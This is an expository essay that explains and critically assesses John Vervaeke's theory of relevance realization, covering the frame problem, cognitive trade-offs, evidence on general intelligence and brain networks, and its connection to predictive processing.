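# John Vervaeke's theory of relevance realization and what it implies for artificial general intelligence

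## The problem of deciding what is relevant

Relevance realization is the process by which an agent comes to treat some information as important and leaves the rest unexamined. The term comes from John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto, who argues that this process is the core of general intelligence. Someone who crosses a room to answer the telephone ignores the number of books on the shelf and the effect of her footsteps on the air. These facts never occur to her, so she doesn't have to consider and reject them. Vervaeke wants to know how a brain, or anything else, could do this.

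Vervaeke earned a degree in cognitive science and then, in 1997, a doctorate in philosophy, according to the *Curriculum Vitae of John Vervaeke*. In the main statement of his theory, *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012) argued that the need to explain relevance realization pervades cognitive science and that a new framework for the field was forming around it. They offered only the beginnings of a theory. Vervaeke came from cognitive science and psychology, Timothy Lillicrap from neuroscience at Queen's University in Ontario, and Blake Richards from pharmacology at Oxford. Vervaeke restated the argument in a 2013 book chapter with Leo Ferraro and in a long series of recorded lectures.

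### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, working in artificial intelligence, named this difficulty the frame problem in 1969, while trying to describe actions and their effects in mathematical logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. If a red object in a house is painted blue and then moved to the garden, the rules don't imply that it is still blue, because they don't exclude a change of colour during the move. The programmer has to add that moving doesn't affect colour and that painting doesn't affect position. With M actions and N properties, that requires nearly M × N extra statements. Logicians have since more or less solved this technical problem by finding ways to state once, for everything, that things stay as they are unless something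 changes them.

Philosophers broadened the frame problem into the question that matters here, which is how an agent knows which facts and side effects bear on what it is doing without checking them all. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) traces this philosophical version to Daniel Dennett and his thought experiment about a robot and a bomb. In Vervaeke's telling, the robot needs a battery, which sits on a wagon next to a lit bomb. The first model considers only the intended effect of pulling the wagon, so it brings the bomb along with the battery. Its designers build a second model that checks side effects, but the bomb goes off while it is calculating how far each wheel will turn and how the grass will bend. The third model can tell relevant side effects from irrelevant ones, but it also blows up, while still compiling a long, accurate list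 of the irrelevant ones.

The third robot is the most important example because labelling a fact irrelevant takes up the time that ignoring it was supposed to save. *Rationality and Relevance Realization*, which Vervaeke wrote with Anna Riedl, defines relevance realization as the process of overcoming this problem.

### Too many paths

Vervaeke approaches relevance through the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, who treated problem solving as a search. On their account, a problem has an initial state (being hungry), a goal state (not being hungry), operations that turn one state into another (walking, throwing something), and path constraints that forbid some sequences of operations, such as burning down the house to cook the food in it. A solution is a sequence of operations that gets from the initial state to the goal state without breaking the constraints.

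If F operations are open at each step and the solver takes D steps, there are F^D sequences. Vervaeke and Ferraro use chess, with about 30 legal moves at each turn and about 60 turns:

30^60 = 3^60 × 10^60 ≈ 4.2 × 10^88

Combinatorial explosion is the growth in the number of possible courses of action beyond what any search could cover. Chess is an example, though the figures are rough and vary between sources. In *Does Meta-space Theory Explain Insight?*, Wolf, Beskin and Dietrich (1995) assume forty moves per player and calculate that a million computers, each checking a million positions a second, would need about 10^100 years to search such a game. For comparison, one estimate puts the number of atoms in the universe at 10^82 and the number of connections between neurons in a brain at about 5 × 10^14.

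*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) repeats the 30^60 count, credits it to the 2012 paper and calls the search "absolutely uncomputable". That is too strong, because a finite search is computable in principle, even if there isn't time to finish it. The combinatorial explosion rules out exhaustive search, but it leaves open whether a cleverer computation could solve the problem.

Newell and Simon's answer was the heuristic, a rule of thumb that confines the search to a promising region. Means-ends analysis, for instance, favours whatever operation shrinks the gap between the present state and the goal. Vervaeke and Ferraro accept that heuristics are necessary but deny that they are enough. A heuristic has to fix the search region in advance. If the region is too narrow, it may exclude the answer, and if it is too wide, the search again takes too long. Heuristics also tend to suit one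 type of problem, according to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. A rule about controlling the centre of a chessboard, for example, does not help someone fix a leaking roof.

Some philosophers think heuristics are enough. People overlook things constantly, so a theory of mind has to explain only tolerable success with tolerable effort. The standard reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, is that this doesn't explain how the heuristic's boundary came to be in the right place. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but that doesn't explain how anyone came to think bananas and mandolins mattered to the task. The reply seems right, but if people merely get by, there is less to explain than it first seemed, and a patchwork of quick, fallible cues might account for much of it.

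### Ill-defined problems and the missing corners

Chess has set rules, but most problems outside games are ill-defined, meaning that the starting point, the goal or the permitted moves are missing at the outset. Vervaeke and Ferraro's example is writing a good paper. Defining the goal as presenting important information doesn't help, because "important" here just means relevant. Copying similar papers doesn't help either, since the writer must already know which similarities count. The solver therefore has to formulate the problem before searching for a solution, and sometimes has to discard that formulation and start again.

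They illustrate the second case with a puzzle that the philosopher Max Black published in 1946. An ordinary chessboard has 64 squares, and 32 dominoes, each the size of two squares, cover it exactly. If two diagonally opposite corners are cut off, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? Most people start laying dominoes in their heads and soon find too many possible layouts to keep track of. But every domino covers one black square and one white, so 31 dominoes must cover 31 of each. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, which the dominoes cannot cover. The solver finds this answer by reframing the problem in terms of colour, not by searching faster, and so rules out a vast number of layouts without examining them.

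Craig Kaplan and Simon gave people the puzzle in a 1990 study, which provides some evidence about who manages this. According to Wolf and colleagues, the fast solvers noticed the colour pattern sooner, and they also noticed a wider range of features that stay constant from one layout to the next. Kaplan and Simon explained this as a search through a second space, made up of different ways of representing the problem. Wolf and colleagues object that this explanation would fit any result, because a person who reframes the problem can be said to have moved through the second space, and one who never does can be said to have had only one representation in hers. They still accept the finding about noticing, which they say does not depend on the theory.

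Vervaeke's theory is open to the same complaint. Calling the shift from covering to colour-counting "relevance realization" names the shift but doesn't predict who will make it or when.

The puzzle is well defined, since the board, the dominoes and the goal are all given from the start. It shows that a fully specified problem can be hopeless under one description and trivial under another. Standard matching algorithms can also decide quickly, without the human solver's flash of insight, whether such a board can be tiled, although somebody first has to see that the puzzle is a matching problem. McCarthy, known for the frame problem, proposed the same board in 1964 as a hard case for automatic theorem provers.

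### One problem or five?

Vervaeke argues that the problem of relevance recurs across cognitive science. Problem solving, categorization, communication, robotics and rationality all presuppose an ability to pick out what is relevant, and he takes this as a sign that the ability is basic to them all.

Categorizing things by similarity requires deciding which of their properties are relevant, because any two things share an indefinite number of properties, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out. A kitchen table and a car, for example, are both smaller than Jupiter. Which properties are relevant can change with the situation even when the objects stay the same. A spouse, a pet, a painting and a can of petrol do not ordinarily form a category, but when the house catches fire, they are all things to get out quickly.

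Communication works similarly. A driver tells a stranger that he is out of gas, and the stranger says there is a station at the corner. Neither mentions that the station is open, or that it sells gasoline and not helium. Paul Grice, a philosopher of language, explained such exchanges with four maxims that speakers assume each other to follow: be truthful, give the right amount of information, put it clearly, and be relevant. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson later argued that a single principle of relevance could replace all four. As for rationality, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak observed that every belief has more implications than anyone could draw, so being reasonable means drawing the ones that bear on the situation. Dennett's robot is the fifth case.

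The problem of deciding what is relevant may be several problems that share a name. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, describes the philosophical objections grouped under the name "frame problem" as only superficially related. Vervaeke is aware of this danger, and in his lecture *Ep. 29 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis* he tries to show that relevance is a unified phenomenon. He and Ferraro argue that the abilities involved depend on one another. Solving a problem takes good categories, and communicating takes problem solving, so what counts as relevant in one has to fit what counts as relevant in the others. This shows that the abilities must be coordinated, but not that a single process underlies them, just as a firm's departments must work together without one department doing all the work. The five cases are decent evidence that one kind of difficulty recurs, but much weaker evidence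 that one mechanism deals with it.

### Where an explanation cannot start

In *Ep. 29 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, Vervaeke argues that if a single process determines what is relevant, an explanation of that process may not rely on anything that itself needs relevance to work. Such an explanation would be like explaining eyesight by a little man inside the head who watches a screen, since the little man would need eyesight too. Vervaeke thinks the obvious candidates all have this problem.

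Mental representations are the ideas and images that stand for things in the world. The philosopher of mind John Searle noted that people always represent a thing under some aspect. A lecturer may represent the object in her hand as a marker, or even as a weapon, but never as the sum of its countless properties. Representing something therefore requires that the relevant properties have already been selected, so representation cannot be where relevance comes from. Vervaeke also cites the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, who asked people to follow several objects moving about a screen. They could say where an object was and yet miss that it had changed from a red X to a blue square. Vervaeke infers that the mind can keep track of a thing before classifying it.

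The experiment does suggest that people can track objects better than they can describe them. But the experimenter chooses which objects they follow, so the experiment doesn't explain how anything becomes worth following. Searle's point also has a gap, because representations could be selective from birth. A frog's eye, for example, responds to small dark moving shapes because it evolved to, not because the frog selected them. Vervaeke accepts that representations feed back into what people find relevant. He argues only that they aren't the ultimate source of relevance.

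The second candidate for explaining relevance is computation, in the sense of rule-governed steps on sentence-like symbols. Vervaeke's argument here borrows from Jerry Fodor, one of the chief defenders of the view that thinking is computation. Logic works because a proposition keeps the same form in every situation. But how much attention the proposition deserves changes from one minute to the next and with each person's history, so its form can't determine its relevance. This is convincing, but it doesn't follow that no computation could work out relevance from the proposition together with its context, since a program can attach a changing priority to an unchanging sentence. Fodor's deeper worry was that the context might be everything a person believes, which makes this an argument about how much computation is required.

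Vervaeke draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that rules alone cannot assign the priorities. The rule "Be kind" doesn't specify how to be kind to different people, and what is kind to a son would be condescending towards a partner and odd towards a stranger. A second rule for applying the first would need a third, and so on. Rule-following must therefore rest at some point on something other than a rule, which Vervaeke, following the philosopher Harold Brown, calls a skill of judgment.

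The regress applies to rules that somebody has to interpret, but it is less clear that it applies to rules that a mechanism embodies. A processor carries out an instruction without consulting a further instruction about how to do so, and the regress stops there. Wittgenstein's argument shows that interpretation has to end somewhere, and a defender of computation can agree and say that it ends in hardware. *Naturalizing relevance realization* claims that no algorithm can solve the problem, but the regress argument alone does not establish this.

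The remaining candidate is the "central executive", psychologists' term for a part of the mind that directs the rest. It fails most plainly, because it would itself need the ability to decide what is relevant, and it would face a combinatorial explosion in the brain's own signals. Vervaeke concludes that relevance realization has to be spread through the brain at every scale, organize itself, and start from goals internal to the organism. He looks for it in how a living thing allocates its resources, above all in a trade-off between efficiency and flexibility.

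### No science of relevance

Vervaeke's last step is to claim that there can be no scientific theory of relevance, only a theory of how agents realize it. He and Ferraro argue that science generalizes over classes, and that the members of a useful class must share properties that are stable and belong to the members themselves. Horses form such a class, which is why a vet can learn from one horse how to treat the next, but events that happen on Tuesdays do not. Relevant things do not form one either, because they have nothing in common except that someone finds them relevant, and they may stop being relevant in a moment.

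They base their solution on Darwin's theory of evolution. No list of features makes organisms fit, since thick fur helps in one place and kills in another. Darwin instead explained how variation and selection keep reshaping organisms to suit their surroundings, so biology did not need an essence of fitness. On this view, relevance is to thinking what fitness is to living. According to a listener's notes on Vervaeke's next lecture, *Ep. 30*, it follows that a mind does not detect relevance as a property already present in objects.

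The analogy with fitness supports the claim that a search for the common features of relevant things would probably fail, and that an account of the process could succeed without it. It is weaker as an argument against a theory of relevance, because biologists do have a science of fitness. They define fitness by expected offspring, measure it and build mathematical models of it. Economists likewise study money, though a banknote's value is not intrinsic to it. The demand for intrinsic properties therefore looks too strict, and relevance could still be defined by its effects. In *Relevance Theory* (2004), Wilson and Sperber define an input as relevant to a person when processing it against what she already assumes makes a worthwhile difference to her picture of the world. Vervaeke could fairly ask what makes a difference worthwhile, but this is still the kind of theory he says cannot exist.

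The more serious problem with the comparison to Darwin is the mechanism. Natural selection doesn't need anyone to judge which variants are better, because some organisms leave more descendants than others. It also works on whole populations over thousands of generations, while Dennett's robot has one body and little time before the bomb goes off. A mind that tried out framings blindly and kept the ones that worked would face the combinatorial explosion again. The comparison therefore helps only if something in the brain can propose good candidates quickly and drop bad ones before they do harm.

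## The proposed mechanism and its link to general intelligence

Vervaeke thinks the brain finds good candidates by managing its use of time and energy. He turns to economics because the use of these resources, unlike representations, rules or a central executive, doesn't presuppose relevance. A neuron uses energy when it fires, whatever its signal stands for, and a minute spent on one task can't be spent on another. Vervaeke and Ferraro call such properties bioeconomical. They govern how much time and energy to spend on reaching a conclusion, whereas logic governs whether it follows from its premises.

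Wojtowicz and Loewenstein (2023), in *Cognition*, also describe thinking as the productive use of mental resources, and argue that economics should keep a central role in cognitive science. But resources have to be used for some purpose, and Vervaeke grounds that purpose in the body. In episode 31 of *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, he argues that an organism has to keep itself going, so some outcomes are good or bad for it before it represents anything. This works well for food and shelter, but it is harder to see how bodily needs would lead someone to attend to the colours of a chessboard. A great deal of learning must come in between, and the theory explains little of it.

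### Efficiency and resiliency

Efficiency means getting the most from limited resources, and resiliency means keeping the flexibility to change. The two conflict because keeping every unused capacity in reserve would waste most of the brain's energy, but dropping them all would leave it less able to adapt when its surroundings changed. Vervaeke proposes that the brain manages this conflict by opponent processing, in which two coupled processes pull in opposite directions and the balance between them shifts with the situation.

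Vervaeke models the mechanism on the body's control of arousal. The sympathetic nervous system speeds up the heart and readies the body for effort, and the parasympathetic system slows the heart and favours rest and digestion. Neither targets the right level of arousal for crossing a road or falling asleep, but the level is usually about right because each system restrains the other. Arousal changes with the situation instead of settling at an average. Someone who was half alert all day would be badly prepared for either activity.

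Opponent processing also makes the comparison with Darwinian evolution more specific. Pressure for resiliency generates options, as mutation does, and pressure for efficiency eliminates those that use too many resources, as competition does, so no central executive has to choose among them.

The arousal example has a weakness, though. When a car comes too close, the sympathetic system takes over because the brain has already registered the car as a threat. Opponent processing explains how the body adjusts its response, but here the adjustment depends on a prior judgment of relevance. Vervaeke could reply that smaller opponent processes produce that judgment, since he thinks they are nested at every scale. For that reply to work, the smallest processes would have to respond to signals that need no interpretation.

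Two aims may also be too few. Del Giudice and Crespi's (2018) general framework for cognitive trade-offs uses four properties: performance, efficiency, robustness and flexibility. Vervaeke's "resiliency" covers both withstanding damage and being able to change, but a system can have one without the other. For example, a habit that survives stress and distraction is robust partly because it is hard to change.

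### Compression and particularization

Vervaeke and colleagues divide the trade-off between efficiency and resiliency into three narrower ones, which Vervaeke presents as examples rather than a complete list. One, between compression and particularization, concerns how widely to apply what the brain has learned. Compression keeps what stays the same across many cases, as a scientist does by drawing a straight line through scattered data points. The line may not touch any of the points, but it predicts values that nobody has measured. Particularization follows the data more closely, like a curve that passes through every point. It captures the details of the current situation but may fail in the next.

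Statisticians describe the same choice by splitting a model's expected squared error into parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is systematic error, typically from a model too simple to capture the real pattern. Variance is error from a model so sensitive that its predictions would change with each new sample. Noise is error that no model could predict. Simplifying a model usually lowers variance and raises bias. Analysts face this tradeoff when estimating where a serial offender lives, because they can either average the positions of the crimes or compute a probability for every cell on the map. Computing probabilities can be far more accurate with fifteen crimes, but the average tends to be more accurate with fewer than nine.

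In *Rationality and Relevance Realization*, Riedl and Vervaeke argue that nobody can fix the best balance in advance, so an organism has to keep finding it. That seems right, but this continual search can still be a computation. Programs routinely hold back some of their data, fit several models to the rest, and keep whichever best predicts the part held back.

Real minds may not follow the usual bias-variance trade-off. Eissa, Gold and colleagues point out in *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off* that the usual pattern assumes people use each strategy as well as its complexity allows. When they don't, the relationship can reverse.

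The labels are also awkward. Vervaeke counts compression as efficient and particularization as resilient, yet a curve that bends to meet every data point is fragile in new situations. He uses resilience in a different sense in the lecture, where he compares a hand, which does many jobs passably, with a toolbox, which is a burden to carry but has the right tool when something unexpected happens. The theory needs to distinguish a large stock of specialized responses, which could make an animal resilient, from a single overfitted response, which would not.

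### Exploitation and exploration

An animal that stays at a good food patch saves effort but may miss a better one, while one that keeps moving eats little. Vervaeke and colleagues suggest that two simple mechanisms could together manage this trade-off. Temporal-difference learning, which Vervaeke and Ferraro call "temporal displacement learning", adjusts the expected value of an action by the gap between the predicted reward and what followed, so it favours actions that have brought rewards. Inhibition of return makes an animal less inclined to return to where it has just been. Psychologists know it mainly from vision. As Chen and Li (2026) describe, an uninformative cue at the edge of view first speeds up responses at that spot and then, typically after more than 200 milliseconds, slows them.

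An example with invented numbers shows how the two combine. Patch A's value starts at 0, and each visit moves it halfway to the reward there, which is 10. Patch B's value stays at 4. A patch's score is its value, minus 4 if the animal visited it on the previous turn, and the animal goes to the patch with the higher score. It starts at A.

| Turn | Score of A | Score of B | Visit | Value of A afterwards |
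|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | start | A | 5 |
| 2 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 4 | B | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 − 4 = 0 | A | 7.5 |
| 4 | 7.5 − 4 = 3.5 | 4 | B | 7.5 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 4 − 4 = 0 | A | 8.75 |
| 6 | 8.75 − 4 = 4.75 | 4 | A | 9.375 |

The animal samples both patches and then settles on the better one, although it has no goal of exploring and nothing in it decides when to stop. This is the most persuasive part of the theory, because it shows how sensible behaviour can come from two processes that don't represent the trade-off.

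But the result depends on the size of the penalty. With a penalty below 1, the animal would never leave A, and with a penalty of 6 or more, it would alternate forever. Even with a penalty of 4, it stays at A from turn 5 onwards for as long as A yields 10, so if B improved to 20, the animal would never find out. Something has to set the penalty to suit the surroundings, and Vervaeke would again propose another layer of opponent processing. The example also starts with two patches and a number for the reward, so somebody has already picked out the patches from everything else in the landscape. Picking them out is the part of the problem that defeated Dennett's robot.

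### Focusing and spreading bets

The remaining trade-off is between concentrating effort on one source of reward and spreading it over several. Concentrating brings more reward if the choice is right, and spreading limits the loss if it is wrong. Investors face the same trade-off. In 2009, Victor DeMiguel and colleagues compared 14 investment models and found that none consistently beat dividing the money equally among the available assets. They estimated that, with 25 assets, the sophisticated models would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal division. Spreading effort therefore makes sense when there is too little evidence to identify the best option. An agent that shifts between the two strategies has to be sensitive in some way to how much it knows.

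Vervaeke credits Lillicrap, his former student, with noticing that AI researchers were already using many of these strategies. His example is the wake-sleep algorithm, a method associated with Geoffrey Hinton for training neural networks. Vervaeke takes this as independent support, and it does show that the trade-offs are useful to a learning system. It also weakens the claim that no algorithm could realize relevance, since algorithms already make the trade-offs he proposes as the mechanism.

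### From test scores to a common ability

In 2013, Vervaeke and Ferraro identified relevance realization with general intelligence, or g. Psychologists infer this common factor from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Vervaeke and Ferraro think this pattern strongly suggests one underlying ability. The tests involve judging similarities, finding patterns and comprehending what one reads or hears, and other research ties g to coping with complex, ill-defined situations. All of this takes relevance realization, so they consider it extremely plausible that relevance realization is the underlying ability.

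The correlations between test scores are well established, and so is the stability of people's scores. Metzen, Stammen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory and general intelligence*, cite a correlation of 0.63 between the same people's scores at ages 11 and 77. A requirement shared by every test explains the correlations between tests only if people differ in how well they meet it and those differences affect their scores. Every test requires people to stay awake and understand the instructions, for example, but nobody thinks that wakefulness explains g. Vervaeke and Ferraro make a good case that nobody could take an intelligence test without relevance realization, but they don't show that high scorers are better at it.

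The correlations might not come from a single ability. Early in the twentieth century, Godfrey Thomson proposed that each test draws on a large sample of small mental elements, which he called bonds. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap, even if no element is involved in every test. Aron Barbey revives this idea in *Network Neuroscience Theory of Human Intelligence* (2017), noting that it accounts for both the general factor and the finer pattern of correlations beneath it. Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is similar but gives a special role to the processes that control attention and working memory. Many different tests use these processes, so a weakness in them limits performance on all those tests.

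Mutualism is a different kind of explanation, in which abilities start out separate and become correlated because they help one another grow. For example, a large vocabulary makes it easier for a child to remember stories, and remembering stories adds to the vocabulary. *Bridging Brain and Cognition* examined test scores from 805 struggling learners aged 5 to 18 and found mostly small, positive links between individual abilities after controlling for the others. Mutualism predicts such links, but an imperfectly measured common cause could also produce them.

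Vervaeke and Ferraro themselves argue that problem solving, categorization and communication depend on one another, which sounds a lot like mutualism. If they are right, these abilities could correlate because they support one another, even if no further ability underlies them.

In the lecture, Vervaeke argues that relevance realization is unified because it is g, and g is unified. This argument fails if g is only a summary of overlapping or mutually supporting processes.

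Vervaeke could retreat to a weaker claim, that the trade-offs are among the processes that many tests share. Kovacs and Conway could accept that, and it would still be an interesting result. To support the stronger claim, researchers would need a measure, separate from any intelligence test, of how well people shift between, say, exploiting and exploring. It would have to predict g better than measures of working memory do. Vervaeke and Ferraro predict that all three trade-offs are related to g, so this part of the theory is testable.

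### Brain rhythms

Vervaeke and Ferraro (2013), in *Relevance, Meaning and the Cognitive Science of Wisdom*, draw their evidence from the brain. Compression integrates information and particularization separates it, so they look for a brain process that alternates between the two. They think it is self-organizing criticality, which they explain with a pile of sand. Falling grains build a stable cone until it grows too steep and an avalanche spreads its base, after which a new cone forms. They argue that groups of neurons similarly fire together for a while, fall out of step and then regroup. Synchronous firing, they suggest, compresses information, and asynchronous firing lets groups specialize. They cite an unpublished manuscript they wrote with Zachary Irving for the claim that this process realizes relevance in the brain and makes people intelligent.

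Their main evidence is a 2008 study by Robert Thatcher and colleagues, who recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 378 children aged 5 to 17 and gave them a standard intelligence test on the same day. The researchers measured how long the signals at pairs of electrodes stayed locked in step, and how long they took to shift before locking again. Children with higher scores had shorter locks, within a range of 100 to 800 milliseconds, and longer shifts, within a range of 40 to 90 milliseconds. Both results had p-values below 0.00001, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the effects aren't necessarily large. In a sample of 378, a simple correlation of about 0.23 would reach this threshold.

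The finding fits the idea that intelligent brains regroup more readily, but it less clearly supports a trade-off. If intelligence depended on balance, locks could be too short as well as too long, and scores should peak in between. Thatcher and colleagues suggest that such limits exist, but they found a trend in one direction. They also measured the timing of the signals and not their function, so the link to compression and particularization is Vervaeke and Ferraro's interpretation.

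### Brain wiring

The other evidence concerns small-world networks. In a regular network, each point connects to its neighbours, so losing one connection does little harm, but a signal needs many steps to cross the network. In a random network, paths are short but there are few tight local groups. A small-world network combines local groups with a few long shortcuts, which Vervaeke and Ferraro regard as a compromise between resiliency and efficiency. Here "efficiency" means short paths, whereas for compression it meant using one function for many purposes.

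They rely on a 2012 study by Nicolas Langer and colleagues, who recorded resting brain activity from 74 adults. The more a person's brain network resembled a small world, the higher the person scored on a test of abstract reasoning. Early studies using brain scans were smaller still, with 19, 29 and 54 people, and their results conflicted. Pamplona and colleagues studied the sample of 29 in *Analyzing the association between functional connectivity of the brain and intellectual performance*. They found a correlation of 0.43 between network efficiency and verbal comprehension, with a p-value of 0.02 before correction for multiple comparisons, but no significant relationship between full IQ and path length.

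Larger studies have mostly gone against the idea. Metzen and colleagues report that Kruschwitz and colleagues (2018) found no significant association between cognitive scores and path length, global efficiency or clustering in 1,096 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans and test results. Metzen and colleagues then analysed four samples with more than 2,000 people in total. They found no significant association between g and global efficiency, or between g and how closely the network resembled a small world, in any sample, although g rose with local clustering in two. *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study* (Petrova, 2026) reports another negative result for whole-brain measures. In that study, the connection patterns of individual regions mattered instead.

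These studies measure slow changes in blood oxygen, while Langer's used electrodes, which pick up much faster activity. They are therefore not strict replications, and a real effect could appear with one method and not the other. Still, an association found in 74 people but not in several much larger samples is weak support for a theory of intelligence.

The most favourable recent result comes from Wilcox, Hemmatian and colleagues (2026), who combined scans of the brain's physical wiring and resting activity in 831 young adults in *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome*. Higher g went with a more small-world architecture, and weak, long-range connections also helped to predict g. Petrova (2026) reports in *Scientists just mapped the brain architecture that underlies human intelligence* that the team checked their findings in a second sample of 145 people,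 and that models using the whole brain predicted scores better than models using any single network.

The 831 people also came from the Human Connectome Project, the source of Kruschwitz's sample and one of Metzen's, so differences between participants are unlikely to explain the conflict. Wilcox and colleagues may have detected something that resting activity alone doesn't reveal, or the small-world result may depend on how they built their model. Someone would have to apply their method to another large sample to find out. We also can't tell from a correlation whether the wiring makes people intelligent or years of mental activity change the wiring.

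Even if the result holds up, it doesn't favour relevance realization over its rivals. Wilcox and colleagues were testing Barbey's theory, which predicts a small-world architecture. That theory grew out of Thomson's bonds model, which explains g without a single underlying ability. The broader finding that g depends on connections across the whole brain has stronger support. *General cognitive function and the brain’s structural connectome* reports it in 38,824 people aged 26 to 84, with stronger effects at older ages. But this finding is equally compatible with process overlap theory and mutualism.

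Barbey's group at the University of Illinois compared several theories of intelligence using brain scans of 297 undergraduates, and Barbey's own theory predicted intelligence best. The comparison did not cover relevance realization, which would have been hard to include because Vervaeke and Ferraro don't specify which connections should matter.

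## The link to predictive processing

Vervaeke's trade-offs need something to adjust them as circumstances change. In 2022 he, Brett Andersen and Mark Miller proposed that the brain does this by changing how much weight it gives to different signals. They took the idea from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and reduces the error by correcting itself or acting. *Predictive Processing and Relevance Realization* argues that the two theories are converging on a solution to the frame problem.

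### Prediction, error and precision

A driver looking for a turning on a road she half remembers expects it 10 metres past a bridge, but it looks more like 20. The difference is the prediction error. Her brain can reduce the error by revising the prediction or by acting to get different input, such as slowing down for a better look. Acting can also make a prediction come true. Reynolds (2024), in *Framing the predictive mind*, gives the example of someone who predicts having a coffee and whose body then moves until he has one. Theorists call this use of action active inference.

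How far the driver should revise her prediction depends on how reliable her memory and her eyesight are. Predictive processing measures reliability by precision, which is the inverse of variance. If one signal's errors are typically half as large as another's, it has a quarter of the variance and so four times the precision. An average weighted by precision combines the prior expectation with the signal:

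estimate = (prior precision × prior + signal precision × signal) / (prior precision + signal precision)

This gives the best estimate if the errors in both are independent and follow a bell curve. For the driver, the prior is 10 and the signal is 20.

| Conditions | Prior precision | Signal precision | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dusk | 1 | 1 | (10 + 20) / 2 | 15 |
| Clear day | 1 | 4 | (10 + 80) / 5 | 18 |
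| Fog | 4 | 1 | (40 + 20) / 5 | 12 |

The same 10-metre error moves her estimate by 8 metres on a clear day but by only 2 in fog. *Metacognitive Feelings* has a similar example, in which a driver on a foggy night relies more on the remembered curve of the road. Precision weighting means adjusting how much influence the errors and the prior expectations have. Many proponents identify it with attention, since attending to something would mean letting its errors count for more.

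### Trade-offs as weights

Andersen, then a doctoral student in evolutionary psychology at the University of New Mexico, came to the idea through a theory of autism. Sander Van de Cruys and colleagues had proposed in 2014 that autistic people give sensory input a high, inflexible weight. Andersen suggested that the opposite tendency underlies positive schizotypy, a set of traits that includes a vivid imagination and resembles mild symptoms of psychosis. In Petersonsphere's *Relevance realization, predictive processing, Peterson, and myth w/ Brett Andersen*, he told Vervaeke that all three trade-offs in the 2012 theory appear along the range from autism to positive schizotypy, and that differences in precision weighting could explain each one.

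He explains the trade-off between particularization and compression most fully. A brain that gives sensory input a high weight adjusts to every detail, so it may mistake noise for a pattern. If the brain gives that input a low weight, it relies on its expectations and generalizes more easily, but it may see patterns that aren't there.

Neither weight is always right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an animal expects 10 berries a day from a bush and always adjusts its estimate by the same fraction of the error.

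| Berries found on two days | Estimates if the fraction is 0.8 | Estimates if the fraction is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 14, then 6 (the bush still averages 10) | 13.2, then 7.4 | 10.8, then 9.8 |
| 20, then 20 (the bush now yields 20) | 18, then 19.6 | 12, then 13.6 |

The high weight works better when the bush has really changed, and the low weight when the yield has only varied by chance. On the first day the animal can't tell which has happened.

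The example also raises a doubt about Andersen's argument that a high sensory weight suits stable environments with little noise. Low noise is a good reason to trust the senses, but stability isn't, because an animal in a stable environment can rely on what it already knows. Andersen may be thinking of how detailed a model is, since a very detailed model works well until conditions change. But a model's detail is separate from how quickly an estimate follows new data, since a brain could revise a detailed model slowly.

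Andersen's version also changes the original theory. Vervaeke counted particularization as resilient, whereas Andersen associates it with stable conditions, where he thinks efficiency matters most. This is an improvement because an overfitted response no longer has to count as resilient.

The other two trade-offs fit the same scheme, at least in outline. An animal would exploit a food patch while it was confident that staying would be worthwhile, and explore when that confidence fell. It would focus by giving most of the weight to one source of reward, and diversify by spreading the weight over several.

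Critics had called precision weighting a "magic modulator", because its defenders could explain almost any behaviour by raising or lowering some weight. Andersen thinks the trade-offs limit such explanations, since any change in a weight should have predictable drawbacks as well as benefits. Predictive processing in turn gives Vervaeke's theory an account of anticipation and a quantity that researchers can put into equations and try to estimate from behaviour. In the Active Inference Institute's *Exploring the Mind*, Vervaeke argues that anticipation and relevance are two halves of one problem, because the further ahead an organism looks, the more possibilities it has to ignore.

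### Vervaeke's later account

In a later talk in Leiden, which the Vervaeke Foundation published, Vervaeke extended his comparison with Darwinian evolution by likening predictive processing to Mendelian genetics. Genes provide the mechanism of inheritance, and populations with this mechanism evolve in a suitable environment. He suggested that, similarly, a brain that tries to reduce prediction error will run into trade-offs, because reducing one kind of error increases another. In his account, the brain will then organize itself into opponent processes that manage these trade-offs, and relevance realization will emerge from those processes.

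His example is the bias-variance trade-off in machine learning. Engineers make neural networks more sensitive, but may then switch off half of a network for part of its training to loosen its fit to the data. Vervaeke describes this back-and-forth as opponent processing "at an institutional level". That seems fair, but the engineers are doing the balancing, so the example doesn't show that a predictive system would develop opponent processes by itself.

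The comparison with genetics has a similar gap. Natural selection occurs when organisms vary, inherit their differences, and leave more or fewer offspring because of them. Vervaeke doesn't give such conditions for when opponent processes will emerge, and a predictive system might instead settle on one tolerable compromise. Researchers could test his proposal by training predictive agents in changing environments and checking whether coupled processes with opposite biases appear without anyone building them in.

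### Reliability and relevance

The main objection to the 2022 proposal is that a signal can be reliable and still not matter. In good light, someone crossing a room to answer the telephone could see exactly how many books are on the shelf, but a faint smell of smoke would matter more to her, even though it is a far less precise signal. *Memory formation as selection* likewise distinguishes precision, which is estimated reliability, from salience, which is significance to the system.

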